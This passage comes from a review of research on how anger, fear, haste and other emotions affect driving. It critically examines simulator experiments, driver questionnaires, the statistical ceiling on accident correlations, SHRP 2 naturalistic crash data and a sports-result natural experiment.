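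In an earlier, smaller experiment, reported in *An Angry Driver Is Not the Same As a Fearful Driver*, Jeon, Yim and Walker had 24 students write for 12 minutes about an experience that had made them either angry or afraid. The frightening memories included nearly drowning and being left alone. The angry students then made more errors than the fearful ones, an average of 1.88 against 1.20, in counts that covered lane keeping, traffic rules, aggressive driving and collisions. But anger had reached 3.58 on a seven-point scale and fear only 2.58, so the fear may have been too weak to affect driving much. The experiment also had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether anger made driving worse or fear made it better.

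In the larger experiment, which did include a neutral group, both anger and happiness made driving worse. Jeon (2016), in *Don't cry while you're driving*, also tested sadness. Among 61 young drivers, the sad and angry groups both made more errors than the neutral group. These experiments add to the case against relying on valence and arousal, because happiness made driving worse although it is pleasant, while fear, which is close to anger on both scales, had no clear effect.

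Evidence about perceived risk is also mixed. In the first study of *Focusing on appraisals*, anger lowered people's estimates of driving risk and fear raised them. But in the 24-person experiment, angry and frightened students rated their own accident risk almost the same, at 3.58 and 3.50 out of 7. Jeon, Yim and Walker suggest this may be because they asked about the students' own driving rather than about risk in general. People may well think that driving in general has become more dangerous without thinking that their own driving has, in which case fear would not necessarily make them slow down.

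A newer experiment, *Factors influencing emotional driving* (Shangguan, Han and colleagues, 2025), induced more emotions but did not compare them one by one. It used data from 40 Chinese drivers who watched short clips meant to produce surprise, disgust, sadness, happiness, fear, anger or no emotion. After watching each clip, they drove 3 km of straight road at about 80 km/h while it kept playing. The researchers dropped 40 of the 280 drives because the driver had not reported the intended emotion, and divided the rest into 132 with high arousal and 108 with low arousal.

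Older and more experienced drivers accelerated less sharply and held a steadier speed. Extraversion, the tendency to be sociable and seek excitement, statistically accounted for part of the link between age and driving, and the strength of this link depended on arousal. Drivers with high neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and emotional instability, benefited less from experience. The same emotion may therefore affect drivers differently, so its average effect may not predict how it affects any one driver.

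Shangguan and colleagues' arousal result is hard to interpret. They describe a scale on which 1 means "extremely excited" and 9 "extremely unexcited", but they classify scores above 5.3 as high arousal. If their description of the scale is right, the labels for the high and low groups are reversed. Even with the right labels, the high-arousal group would combine angry, frightened and happy drivers, who behaved differently in the other experiments.

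### Driving in a hurry

Time pressure changes driving even when no other road user has done anything wrong. In *The effects of time pressure on driver performance and physiological activity* (Rendon-Velez, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2016), 54 people drove the same 6.9 km of simulated city road twice, first at leisure and then with a time limit of about 80% of their first time. A recorded passenger spoke every 15 seconds, chatting on the first drive and complaining about being late on the second.

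Average speed rose from 44 to 53 km/h and top speed from 89 to 110 km/h. Drivers braked harder and kept less steadily to their lane. When they followed another car, their smallest gap shrank from 4.1 seconds on average to 1.0 second, which was too short for a hard stop in the braking example above. Driving this way saved them about 85 seconds on a nine-minute journey.

The hurried drive always came after the leisurely one, so practice might explain some of the change. Practice probably does not explain the higher speed, because drivers had already completed a training drive on the same road, and their average speed did not rise between that drive and the leisurely one.

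Haste can make drivers more attentive even as it leads them to accept smaller safety margins. The hurried drivers looked for traffic earlier when approaching junctions. Rendon-Velez and colleagues also cite a 1998 experiment in fog, in which drivers on a fixed schedule kept a steadier gap when the car ahead slowed down, apparently because they were more alert.

Hurried drivers seem to know that they are taking risks, unlike angry drivers in the appraisal account. Their rating of how risky the drive felt rose from 23 to 53 out of 100, and their confidence that they could drive in similar real-world conditions fell from 85 to 65. So more time or a later deadline would probably help them more than a warning about danger.

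Researchers at Seikei University in Japan have studied impatience as a distinct state. In *Analysis of Characteristics of Driving Behavior Caused by Impatience of Driver*, Yamakoshi and Takemoto (2021) used a simulator to put people in city situations where they were short of time or could not drive as they wished. In a second simulator study, *Examination of Driving Behavior Indices to Detect Impatient State of Driver*, Yamakoshi and Takemoto (2023) looked for signs of impatience in how people worked the controls and how the car moved. The Japanese word they use, *aseri*, covers feeling flustered as well as being in a hurry, so their subject is somewhat broader than time pressure.

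Coeugnet, Forrierre and colleagues studied nurses who drive between patients' homes and found that a tight schedule did not necessarily make them feel rushed (*Time pressure and regulations on hospital-in-the-home (HITH) nurses*). Uncertainty about the care and the journey contributed to feeling rushed, which then affected their driving and their emotions. In *Impatience and time pressure*, 48 people watched films that each ended with their imagined car having to stop in the road. Half the participants first imagined being short of time. Their impatience depended partly on how long they expected the stop to last. Impatience was an unpleasant state of raised arousal, which puts it in the same part of Russell's circle as anger and fear.

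Whether these changes require anger is not fully settled. Rendon-Velez and colleagues found that drivers sped up, followed more closely and braked harder without provocation from other traffic, but the drivers may not have been calm. Their frustration rose from 21 to 49 out of 100, and a passenger who complained four times a minute may have annoyed them. The experiment did not measure anger. Roidl's experiment suggests that anger adds to the effect of haste, since all the drivers were given the same instruction to hurry and the angrier ones drove faster. But the drivers who felt most hurried may have been both the angriest about delays and the fastest afterwards, and Roidl did not measure haste in this experiment.

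## What driving-style and anger questionnaires predict

A simulator experiment usually involves a few dozen people for about an hour. Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask thousands of drivers about years of ordinary driving, including crashes, which are too rare for most experiments to capture. The drawback is that drivers describe themselves and, in many studies, also report their own crashes.

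### The four main questionnaires

Researchers mostly use four questionnaires. In each, they look for factors, which are groups of items that people tend to answer similarly.

| Questionnaire | What drivers rate | Sample item | Usual factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving Anger Scale | How angry a situation would make them | "Someone is slow in parking and is holding up traffic" | Three in the short version: hostile gestures, delays, threats to safety |
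| Driving Anger Expression Inventory | How often they react in a certain way when angry | "I bump the other driver's bumper with mine" | Verbal, physical, using the vehicle, constructive |
| Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ) | How often they do something wrong | "Fail to notice a pedestrian crossing" | Violations and errors, sometimes split further |
| Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory (MDSI) | How well a statement describes them | "Enjoy the excitement of dangerous driving" | Reckless, angry, anxious, careful |

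The long version of the Driving Anger Scale has six factors. According to *The Path to Driving Aggression and Crash Risk*, two of them, discourtesy and traffic obstructions, largely duplicate each other and correlate at 0.80 to 0.88 in some samples. The scale also leaves out newer irritations, such as interruptions from in-car technology. A more recent alternative, the Measure for Angry Drivers, has 23 items about danger from others, delays and aggression from others.

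The Driving Anger Scale measures how easily people become angry, and the Expression Inventory measures what they do about it. *Expressing Anger Is More Dangerous than Feeling Angry when Driving* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two drivers equally angry at a slow car in front. One yells, makes a rude gesture and speeds up, while the other follows and keeps driving safely.

James Reason and colleagues introduced the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ) around 1990 to separate deliberate violations from unintended errors, which they thought needed different remedies. It has no official scoring system, so researchers usually derive the factors from their own data. Even so, *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* (de Winter, Dodou and Stanton, 2015) reports that violations and errors almost always emerge as factors, and that the number of items and factors made no significant difference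 to how well the scores predicted accidents.

The MDSI originally had eight styles in four domains, but translators have regrouped them. In *Effect of personality traits on driving style*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2018) reduced the inventory to 12 items and four styles for Chinese drivers, including one style that combined anger with high speed. A high "angry" score may therefore reflect somewhat different driving in different countries.

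### Driving anger and reported behaviour

*The association between driving anger and driving outcomes* (Zhang and Chan, 2016) combined 51 studies from two decades. Driving anger correlated 0.312 with aggressive driving, 0.243 with risky driving and 0.179 with driving errors. Anger scores therefore account for about 10% of the differences between drivers in aggressive driving, 6% in risky driving and 3% in errors (the squares of the correlations). The correlations with accidents and near misses were weaker, though statistically significant.

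Some of the link between anger scores and aggressive driving may come from the wording of the questionnaires. The Chinese DBQ in *Driving Anger, Aberrant Driving Behaviors, and Road Crash Risk* includes the items "Give chase when angered by another driver" and "Drive fast when in bad mood". Drivers who report often doing these things are also reporting that they are often angry or in a bad mood. In that survey of 1,974 drivers, anger scores accounted for 36% of the variation in these emotional violations, 21% in deliberate violations such as ignoring traffic lights, and only 7% in errors.

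The survey also suggests that crash risk depends on what makes drivers angry. Drivers who became angry at delays reported more violations and errors, and through these a higher crash risk (a combined measure of tickets, lapses of concentration, near misses and crashes). This standardised effect was 0.137 for anger at delays, 0.073 for anger at hostile gestures and practically zero (0.004) for anger at threats to safety. Drivers who were angriest about threats to safety reported slightly fewer deliberate violations, perhaps because they care more about safety. A total anger score adds all three kinds together, so a driver angered by delays can get the same score as one angered by danger.

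Zhang and Chan found that anger predicted risky driving better among young drivers than among old ones. They also found that the link between anger and aggression differed between countries and had weakened over time. It is hard to know how much of this reflects real change, because studies define and measure aggressive driving differently. In *What drives road rage?*, Love and Nicolls (2025) called this inconsistency a major limitation of the 148 articles they reviewed. Drivers in those studies reported both their own psychology and their own aggression, so even the review's most consistent findings may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

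### Why correlations with accidents are small

De Winter and colleagues combined 67 samples, totalling 57,480 participants, and found a correlation of 0.13 between DBQ violations and self-reported accidents. For errors, the correlation was 0.09 across 56 samples. Violation scores therefore account for less than 2% of the variation in reported accidents, but accidents depend so much on luck that even a perfect measure of a driver's risk would predict them poorly.

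The limit follows from a short calculation. A driver's accident liability is the number of accidents they would average over many periods like the one in the study. Suppose liability has mean m and variance V across drivers. The number of accidents a driver actually has varies by chance around their liability. For rare, independent events, the variance due to chance equals the liability, so it averages m across drivers. The total variance in accident counts is therefore V + m, where V comes from differences in liability and m from chance.

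Luck is unrelated to liability, so the covariance between liability and accident counts is just V. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the highest correlation that any predictor of liability can reach:

r_max = V / √(V × (V + m)) = √(V / (V + m))

With k = m²/V, this becomes the formula that de Winter and colleagues use, r_max = √(m / (m + k)). The more drivers differ in liability, the smaller k is. If liability follows an exponential distribution, with most drivers low and a few very high, then V = m² and k = 1. If it is spread evenly between 0 and 2m, then V = m²/3 and k = 3.

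| Mean accidents per driver (m) | Ceiling if k = 1 | Ceiling if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16, typical of three years of official records | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 0.5, typical of three years of self-reports | 0.58 | 0.38 |

An observed correlation is the predictor's correlation with liability multiplied by this ceiling. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.13 by a ceiling of 0.58 gives about 0.23, and dividing it by a ceiling of 0.38 gives about 0.34. DBQ violations would then account for between 5% and 12% of the real differences in liability, which is still weak but several times more than the raw correlation's figure of less than 2%.

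De Winter and colleagues reanalysed data from 975 new British drivers, who answered four surveys over three years and reported an average of 0.72 accidents each over that period. If all the drivers had the same liability, about 49% would have had no accident. A uniform distribution of liability predicts 53%, and an exponential distribution predicts 58%. In fact, 56% reported none, so on this rough check a k between 1 and 3 seems reasonable.

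The ceiling should also rise as accidents accumulate. In the same data, the correlation between violations and accidents averaged 0.14 within single surveys and reached 0.24 across all four combined. The formula predicts a rise to between 0.23 and 0.26. Combining the surveys also made the DBQ scores more reliable, so the close match is partly luck. Differences in age, gender and mileage do not seem to explain the correlation, because violations predicted accidents about equally well after adjusting for them.

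DBQ error scores are harder to interpret. Accident risk falls sharply in the first few years of driving as people gain skill, but their error scores stay roughly constant. De Winter and colleagues suggest that people forget their errors or compare themselves with equally inexperienced drivers. One error item, about hitting something while reversing, describes an accident, so it predicts accidents partly because it measures them.

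### The dispute over shared method

The psychologist Anders af Wåhlberg has argued for years that most of the link between the DBQ and accidents is an artefact. When drivers report both their violations and their accidents, anything that affects both answers creates a correlation. A driver who plays down everything will report few of either, and one who remembers incidents well will report many of both, even if violations have no effect on accidents. Researchers call this common method variance.

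In *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents* (2011), af Wåhlberg, Dorn and Kline tested DBQ scores against both self-reported and recorded accidents in four samples of private and professional drivers. The scores predicted the accidents that drivers reported but not those in state or company records. The limit that low accident counts place on correlations doesn't explain this difference, since these samples had more recorded accidents than self-reported ones. In a later reanalysis, *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor*, af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman concluded that the true correlation between violations and accidents is probably very close to zero, and below 0.07. They attributed the higher published figures to research methods and selective publication.

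De Winter and colleagues found an average correlation of just 0.04 between violations and recorded accidents across seven samples. This seems to support the objection, but the samples had only about 1,800 people in total, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±0.06. If violations correlated 0.23 with liability, official records with 0.16 accidents per driver should show a correlation of about 0.08. The existing data cannot show whether the true correlation in such records is 0.08 or zero.

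Violations reported on the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ) correlated 0.24 with speed as measured by instruments or observers, across 20 samples with 6,353 drivers. Most of these drivers came from one study, which unobtrusively measured the speed of 5,047 people on the road and found a correlation of 0.23. Because speed was not self-reported, the way people tend to answer questionnaires cannot explain the correlation. People who admit to violations therefore do drive somewhat faster, though this doesn't prove that they have more accidents.

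The rise from 0.14 to 0.24 in the combined surveys is a weaker reply, because someone who plays down their violations and accidents in one survey probably does so in the next. Combining surveys would strengthen a correlation that came from this habit, just as it would strengthen a real one.

In *Real or Imagined?*, Barraclough, af Wåhlberg and colleagues surveyed 214 motorists twice over two months to test one possible bias, the tendency to present oneself in a good light. Motorists with more of this tendency had much lower DBQ scores, but the tendency was unrelated to the crashes and offences in the study. It would have to affect both the scores and these outcomes to create a false link between them. Other shared influences, such as memory, could still do so, but the result weakens the most familiar version of the objection. In *Personality versus traffic accidents*, af Wåhlberg, Barraclough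 and Freeman also found no sign of shared-method effects in studies of personality tests, though they judged these tests weak predictors compared with a driver's previous accidents.

The link with speed is therefore fairly secure, but the link with accidents is uncertain. The true correlation with accidents could be 0.13 or much closer to zero. Larger studies using recorded accidents could resolve this, preferably over enough years for most drivers to have had at least one.

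### Self-reports against measured driving

Studies comparing what drivers report with what instruments record have given mixed results. *Comparison of Findings Reported by Self-Report and Objective Measures Of Driving Exposure* (2017) retained 20 of 4,426 articles and found general agreement in some and inconsistencies in others. Kaye, Lewis and Freeman (2018), in *Comparison of self-report and objective measures of driving behaviour and road safety*, called for more studies that compare "like with like", for instance by checking answers about speeding against recorded speeding. One of the samples that de Winter and colleagues collected came close to this. In that sample, self-reported violations correlated at 0.43 with the percentage of time that 175 drivers spent above the speed limit.

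The MDSI has predicted broad measures of risk reasonably well. *The value of self-report measures as indicators of driving behaviors* compared the scores of 151 young drivers with data from recorders in their cars and added a second study of 80. Drivers who described their driving as reckless had more recorded risky events, and those who described it as careful or anxious had fewer.

It did much worse with finer details. For *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024) had 62 German drivers complete the MDSI and then drive a Porsche Cayenne around a 72 km circuit. They analysed how each person drove through 49 bends on rural roads, hoping that self-reports could help engineers personalise the steering of automated cars. If they had classified people by their highest raw score, 87% would have counted as careful drivers. That didn't match the impression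 of the researchers in the passenger seat, so the team instead used each driver's scores relative to the rest of the sample.

Haselberger and colleagues tested 1,080 correlations between six driving-style scores and 180 measures of driving. They found 31 that were significant at the 0.01 level, where chance alone would produce about 11. The 31 represent fewer than 31 separate findings, because many of the measures summarise the same acceleration data in different ways. Drivers who scored higher for risky driving accelerated harder (correlations of up to 0.47), and those who scored higher for anxious driving tolerated less sideways acceleration in bends. None of the scores was a good substitute for measuring how drivers cut corners or positioned the car.

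The angry score produced one significant correlation out of 180, when chance would produce about two. It was negative and probably meant that drivers with high angry scores had less sideways acceleration while braking. This is weak evidence against the questionnaire because the drivers had a researcher beside them and the analysis left out stretches with oncoming traffic, so people who are hostile to other road users had little opportunity to show it.

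### Feeling, expressing and dwelling on anger

Qu and colleagues tested whether expressing anger is more dangerous than feeling it. They had 38 people drive 3.6 km of simulated city streets and then fill in both anger questionnaires. Drivers with higher scores on the Driving Anger Scale spent more time speeding (correlation 0.389) but did not have significantly more crashes (0.271). Crashes correlated significantly with expressing anger verbally (0.580) and physically, such as through hostile gestures (0.353). The paper's title states as a general conclusion that expressing anger is more dangerous.

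The data are too thin to show that physical expression of anger predicts crashes better than felt anger does. The mean and standard deviation of the crash counts imply only 14 crashes, by 11 of the 38 drivers. With 38 drivers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.32 to be significant, so physical expression was significant and felt anger was not, although the two correlations hardly differ. The paper tests each correlation against zero but doesn't test the difference between them.

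The highest correlation, between verbal anger and crashes, is also suspicious. At 0.37 crashes per driver and k = 1, even a perfect measure of liability would be expected to correlate with crashes at only about 0.52, which is lower than the correlation for verbal anger. Drivers may differ more in liability than the formula assumes, but chance in a small sample is a more likely explanation. Task order might also have contributed, since people who had just crashed may have judged their own temper more harshly.

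*The Path to Driving Aggression and Crash Risk* surveyed 421 Chinese drivers and found that their crashes over three years correlated more strongly with verbal expression of anger (0.203) than with trait driving anger (0.110). Physical expression and use of the vehicle to express anger, which the survey measured together, had about the same correlation as trait anger (0.105). Shouting is unlikely to cause many crashes in itself, but it may be a sign of more intense anger or weaker self-control, or drivers may recall shouting more easily than a feeling.

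The survey also measured anger rumination, the habit of repeatedly going over an infuriating event. Rumination correlated 0.128 with crashes. In the researchers' statistical model, about a fifth of the effect of trait anger on aggressive expression ran through rumination, and the rest was direct. This is consistent with the experiments in which anger occupied drivers' thoughts, and it could help explain why some people stay angry long after a provocation. However, every measure came from the same online questionnaire, completed once, so the survey cannot show whether rumination leads to aggression, and the shared-method objection applies.

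### Eight emotions on an expressway

A questionnaire measures a driver's usual tendencies, so how useful it is to an emotion-sensing car may depend on what the driver feels at the time. In *The Moderating Effects of Emotions on the Relationship Between Self-Reported Individual Traits*, Liu, Wang and Guo (2021) studied this with 78 drivers on a real expressway in China. The drivers first completed a DBQ and a questionnaire on sensation seeking, the desire for new and intense experiences. Each then drove about 23 km eight times, with a different emotion induced for each drive.

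Before each drive, the researchers used pictures, memories or prizes, followed by films, to produce the emotion. They reinforced it with reminders and an imagined situation, such as being late for work in the anxiety drive. Every minute, the driver rated their pleasure, arousal and sense of dominance from 0 to 100. Instruments recorded speed, acceleration and pressure on the accelerator, and a passenger counted overtakings and lane changes, including those without a signal. Liu and colleagues combined these recordings and counts into a measure of risky driving, then tested whether stronger emotion changed the link between risky driving and the questionnaire scores.

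| Emotion | Change in the link with DBQ score | Change in the link with sensation seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | +0.231 | Not significant |
| Anger | +0.182 | Not significant |
| Anxiety | +0.168 | +0.248 |
| Contempt | Not significant | +0.172 |
| Surprise | −0.137 | Not significant |
| Helplessness | −0.245 | −0.195 |
| Fear | −0.254 | Not significant |
| Relief | −0.442 | −0.137 |

In the anger drives, the link between DBQ score and risky driving was 0.874 at average anger. It rose by 0.182, to about 1.06, when anger was one standard deviation higher, and fell to about 0.69 when anger was one standard deviation lower. Anger and pleasure seem to increase the differences between drivers, while fear reduces them.

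Liu and colleagues infer that anger promotes risky driving, but the interaction between anger and DBQ score does not show this alone. If anger only strengthened the link between DBQ scores and risky driving, people with low scores would drive more carefully when angry. Showing that anger makes drivers riskier in general would require comparing angry drives with neutral ones, and they describe no neutral drive.

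The size of the basic link is also hard to believe. It ranged from 0.735 to 0.920 across the eight emotions, while de Winter and colleagues found 0.24 between DBQ violations and measured speed. The statistical model corrects for measurement error, which raises the figures, and Liu and colleagues adjusted it until it fitted the data. They also split each drive into five parts and counted each part as an observation, which gave 390 observations per emotion from only 78 people and overstates the certainty of the results.

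The road may also have influenced the results. Induced anger tends to fade, so drivers may have been angriest mainly in the first kilometres. Because all the angry drives went in the same direction, any effect of that stretch of road would look like an effect of strong anger. The anxiety result could partly reflect haste, because the drivers were imagining that they were late. Emotion plausibly affects drivers differently depending on their habits, but the exact figures are not a sound basis for designing a car.

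### Groups, individuals and moments

Even a weak correlation can be useful for comparing large groups. Suppose drivers average 0.5 accidents in three years, k = 1, DBQ scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation of 0.13 is real. The 10% of drivers with the highest violation scores would then average about 0.70 accidents, and the 10% with the lowest scores about 0.30. With a correlation of 0.04 and 0.16 recorded accidents per driver, the averages would be about 0.19 and 0.13. Either difference could matter to a researcher studying which drivers would benefit most from training.

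Questionnaires are much worse at ranking individuals. In the first of these scenarios, more than half of the drivers in the highest-scoring tenth would have no accident in three years. Among the 975 new drivers, those who had reported an accident scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on violations than those who hadn't. A randomly chosen driver from the accident group would therefore have a higher violation score than a randomly chosen driver from the other group only about 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. People would probably also answer less honestly if a licence or an insurance premium depended on their score.

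None of these scores can distinguish one moment from another for the same driver, because they are designed to stay the same from day to day. A car could use a driver's score as a starting point for interpreting their driving, especially if emotion does exaggerate existing habits. But the driver who quarrels on the phone has the same score before and after the call, so the car would have to detect the change in some other way.

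## Emotion and crashes on real roads

To find out whether a driver's mood contributed to a crash, researchers need to know how the driver felt just before it. In a naturalistic driving study, researchers film volunteers' everyday driving for months. Some volunteers crash, and the footage can give some indication of how they felt beforehand.

### Filming 3,500 drivers

The largest such study was part of the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2). *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (Virginia Tech, 2016) reports that the university's transportation institute and several partners equipped the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers at six American sites and recorded every trip for one to two years per driver. *Risk Factors Re-evaluation with Bayesian Network Using SHRP 2 Data* (Han and Guo, 2024) lists four camera views: the driver's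 face, the driver's hands, the road ahead and the road behind. Other sensors recorded speed, pedal use, acceleration and the distance to vehicles in front.

The recordings contain more than 1,600 crashes, many of them trivial. Researchers often leave out low-risk tyre strikes, such as hitting a kerb, and analyse the remaining 905. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes* notes that these still range from severe to minor. Most of them may therefore not have hurt anyone.

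Footage of crashes alone cannot show that a behaviour is dangerous, because drivers may behave the same way for hours without crashing. Coders therefore also watched more than 19,000 short clips of ordinary driving. According to *Multitasking additional-to-driving* (2020), the number of clips from each driver was proportional to their hours at the wheel, and all the clips came from driving above 5 mph. The share of clips that show a behaviour is thus an estimate of how much driving time it takes up.

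### What an odds ratio of 9.8 means

Dingus, Guo and Hankey (2016), in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, used the 905 crashes to estimate the risk of driving while visibly angry, sad, crying or agitated. They obtained an odds ratio of 9.8 relative to "model driving", in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 49 crashes involved a visibly emotional driver and 1,000 involved a model driver, while the clips of ordinary driving included 50 emotional drivers and 10,000 model drivers. The odds of emotion are 49/1,000 = 0.049 in the crashes and 50/10,000 = 0.005 in the clips, so the odds ratio is 0.049/0.005 = 9.8. Because the clips are a sample of driving time, this ratio estimates how many times as high the crash rate is for emotional drivers as for model drivers. A rate 9.8 times as high is 880%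 higher. Mental Floss' *Scientists Identify Most Dangerous Driving Distractions* incorrectly gives the increase as 980%.

Even at that rate, a visibly upset driver will almost certainly finish the trip safely. Dingus, in *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results*, gives the total distance as about 32.5 million miles, so the 905 crashes averaged about one every 36,000 miles. That average includes drunk, distracted and speeding drivers, so model drivers must crash less often. At 9.8 times their rate, an upset driver would crash at most about once every 3,700 miles.

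### A large risk and a small share of crashes

How many crashes visible emotion accounts for depends on how common it is. Let p be the share of driving time in which drivers are visibly emotional, and let OR be the odds ratio, treated as a ratio of crash rates. If all other driving has a risk of 1, the total risk is (1 − p) + p × OR, which equals 1 + p(OR − 1). The part p(OR − 1) would disappear if emotional drivers were as safe as everyone else. The share of crashes attributable to emotion is therefore:

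p(OR − 1) / (1 + p(OR − 1))

Figures in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, give an upper limit for p, the share of driving with visible emotion. Drivers were visibly affected by drink or drugs, drowsiness or emotion in 1.92% of ordinary driving, with a combined odds ratio of 5.2, which is roughly an average over the impaired time. Emotion alone has an odds ratio of 9.8. If it makes up a fraction w of the impaired time, and the rest is no safer than model driving, then 9.8w + (1 − w) cannot exceed 5.2. So w is at most 0.48, and p is at most about 0.92%. The true value of p is probably much lower, perhaps around 0.2%, because drowsiness is likely to make up most of the impairment.

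| Factor | Share of driving time | Odds ratio | Attributable share of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible emotion, assuming 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.8 | 1.7% |
| Visible emotion, upper limit | 0.92% | 9.8 | 7.5% |
| Distraction | 50% | 2 | 33% |

The distraction row uses rounded figures from Virginia Tech, which reported that distraction more than doubles crash risk and occupies more than half of driving time. Distraction is far less dangerous per minute than visible emotion, but it accounts for many more crashes because drivers are distracted much more often.

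Even 1.7% is somewhat too high, because the formula assumes that all other driving is as safe as model driving. If half of that other driving is distracted and carries double the risk, its average risk is 1.5 times that of model driving. Emotional driving is then only about 6.5 times as dangerous as other driving (9.8/1.5), and the attributable share falls to about 1.1%. Dingus acknowledges that using model driving as the baseline raises the odds ratios.

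On the same assumptions, only about 12 of the 905 crashes and 38 of the 19,000 clips would show visible emotion. With numbers this small, the standard error of the log odds ratio would be about √(1/12 + 1/38), or 0.33, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 5 to 19. Visible emotion would still be associated with a much higher crash rate, but the size of the increase would be very uncertain.

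### Did the emotion cause the crashes?

Virginia Tech announced the result in causal terms, saying that drivers "increase their crash risk nearly tenfold" by driving while upset. There are several reasons to doubt that emotion causes the whole increase.

The ratio combines anger, sadness, crying and agitation, so it isn't an estimate for anger alone. Angry and frightened drivers behaved very differently in the simulator, and the same may be true of angry and crying drivers on real roads. One of these states could account for most of the risk.

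Coders could also count only the emotion they saw, so they would have classed an angry driver with a blank face as calm. Some faces were barely visible. When the AAA Foundation studied drowsiness in the same recordings, it had to exclude 204 of the 905 crashes because the driver's eyes were hidden for too long or the driver was not in the seat the whole time.

Research on drowsiness suggests how much coders can miss. Dingus reports that when researchers measured how long drivers' eyelids were closed, they found drowsiness in about 6% of ordinary driving, three times as much as all visible impairment combined. The odds ratio for this broader measure was only 2.80. A better measure of emotion would probably also find more of it, at a lower average risk. If mild irritation took up 5% of driving time and raised the crash rate by half, it would account for about 2.4% of crashes, more than the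 estimate for visible emotion. The upper limit of 7.5% therefore applies only to emotion that coders could see.

In some crashes the emotion may have come too late to be a cause. Dingus describes coders reviewing each crash from 20 seconds before the event that set it off until 10 seconds afterwards. If the coders counted emotion from those final 10 seconds, some of it could have been a reaction to the crash. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the coders judged impairment only from the 20 seconds before the accident, which would mostly avoid this problem. But a driver could still have become angry during those 20 seconds at the car they were about to hit.

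A driver's emotion and a crash may have a common cause. A quarrel with a passenger, for example, may upset a driver and also make them keep looking away from the road. Road conditions can also affect both emotion and crash risk. In *How are Drivers' Stress Levels and Emotions Associated with the Driving Context?*, Tavakoli, Lai and colleagues (2022) analysed drivers' heart rates and facial expressions in a naturalistic study. Drivers showed more positive emotions and fewer abrupt rises in heart rate at higher speeds, which they mostly reached on highways. Han and Guo found that heavy traffic and junctions were among the factors most closely tied to crashes and near-crashes. A busy city junction could therefore make a driver tense and raise the risk of a crash, even if the tension had no effect on the driving.

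Researchers could deal with much of this by comparing emotional and calm moments from the same drivers on similar roads, but with perhaps 50 crashes and clips showing emotion in total, they would have very little to compare. The true effect of visible emotion is probably well below 9.8, although hidden anger among drivers classed as calm would lower the estimate.

### Bad decisions or poor control

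*Effects of driving anger on driver behavior* (Precht, Keinath and Krems, 2017) used SHRP 2 recordings to study how angry drivers behave. Braun and colleagues summarise the result as more deliberate aggression but no effect on driving performance. This fits the simulator finding that anger changes a driver's style more than their skill, and these drivers were in their own cars, where they risked real injuries and fines.

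Smaller studies outside the laboratory also link anger to aggressive driving. Braun and colleagues cite an on-road study of 44 people by Mesken and colleagues (2007) and driving diaries kept by 100 British drivers. *Emotional driving* (2026) reports that Kadoya and colleagues found that taxi drivers in Japan drove faster when they were angry or sad, but not when they were happy or relaxed. These samples are too small to show much about crashes.

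A newer analysis, *From emotion to safety-critical events* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), studied 193 naturalistic driving events that involved emotion and lasted 7.8 hours in total. The drivers made more errors of judgement than of performance. In 80% of the crashes and 67% of the near-crashes, the driver showed emotion and then made an error before the crash or near-crash.

We would expect this sequence if emotion leads to bad decisions, and it makes it less likely that the emotion was usually a reaction to the crash. It doesn't show how much emotion raises the risk, since all the events involved emotion. The exception was drivers whose anger had "integral" triggers, which presumably means triggers in the driving itself. They were more likely to make an error before they showed any emotion, so a car would detect a problem earlier from their driving than from their faces.

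Han and Guo distinguish errors of judgement from errors of performance, a distinction close to the one between driving style and skill. Errors of judgement include aggressive driving, speeding, illegal passing, following too closely and deliberately ignoring signals or stop signs. Errors of performance include missing a signal, forgetting the blind spot and braking suddenly or improperly. When Han and Guo modelled 24 possible risk factors together, using about 8,400 crashes and near-crashes, errors of judgement were the most important. NEJM Journal Watch reports that Dingus and colleagues found an odds ratio of 11.1 for such errors. Timaru District Council (2026), in New Zealand, quotes a figure of 35 from the same paper by Dingus and colleagues for general aggressive driving.

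Part of this is almost true by definition, because coders label driving as aggressive when it looks dangerous. Still, a car can measure speed and following distance directly. The 24 factors did not include emotion, so Han and Guo's analysis cannot show whether knowing a driver's mood would improve a prediction already based on how they drive. If anger causes crashes mainly by making people speed and tailgate, knowing the driver's mood might add little.

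### After a lost football game

*Emotional driving* partly avoids the common-cause problem by using the results of professional sports games in Florida. When bookmakers expect a close game, whether the home team wins depends largely on chance. The crowd, roads and time of day should be similar either way, so a difference in driving afterwards might come from how the fans feel.

The researchers used ten-minute average traffic speeds within 5 km of the stadiums from 2015 to 2019. Their main analysis covered 84 American football games, 58 of which bookmakers had expected to be close. In the hour after the home team lost a game expected to be close, traffic near the stadium was up to 3 mph faster than after a win. To check whether chance could explain this, they shuffled the game results 150 times, and the shuffled data did not reproduce the effect. They found nothing similar after basketball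 games, which drew smaller crowds in denser city traffic.

The cause of the speed difference is less certain than the difference itself. The researchers measured traffic but not drivers' emotions, and their averages include people who had not been to the game. If half the drivers were home fans, those fans would have had to drive about 6 mph faster to raise the average by 3 mph. Disappointed fans may instead have left earlier or at different times, which would thin out the traffic and let everyone go faster. The researchers acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

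They attribute the effect to suspense followed by disappointment, but they found no consistent rise in speed for losses in games that were still close at half-time, which should have been at least as tense. An earlier study they cite (Wood et al., 2011) found more traffic deaths near the winning team's location after close games. If both results are right, excitement may matter as much as anger.

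There were 22 crashes in the hour after losses and 18 in the hour after wins. Both counts are far above the level on comparable days without a game, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

### Aggressive driving in the population

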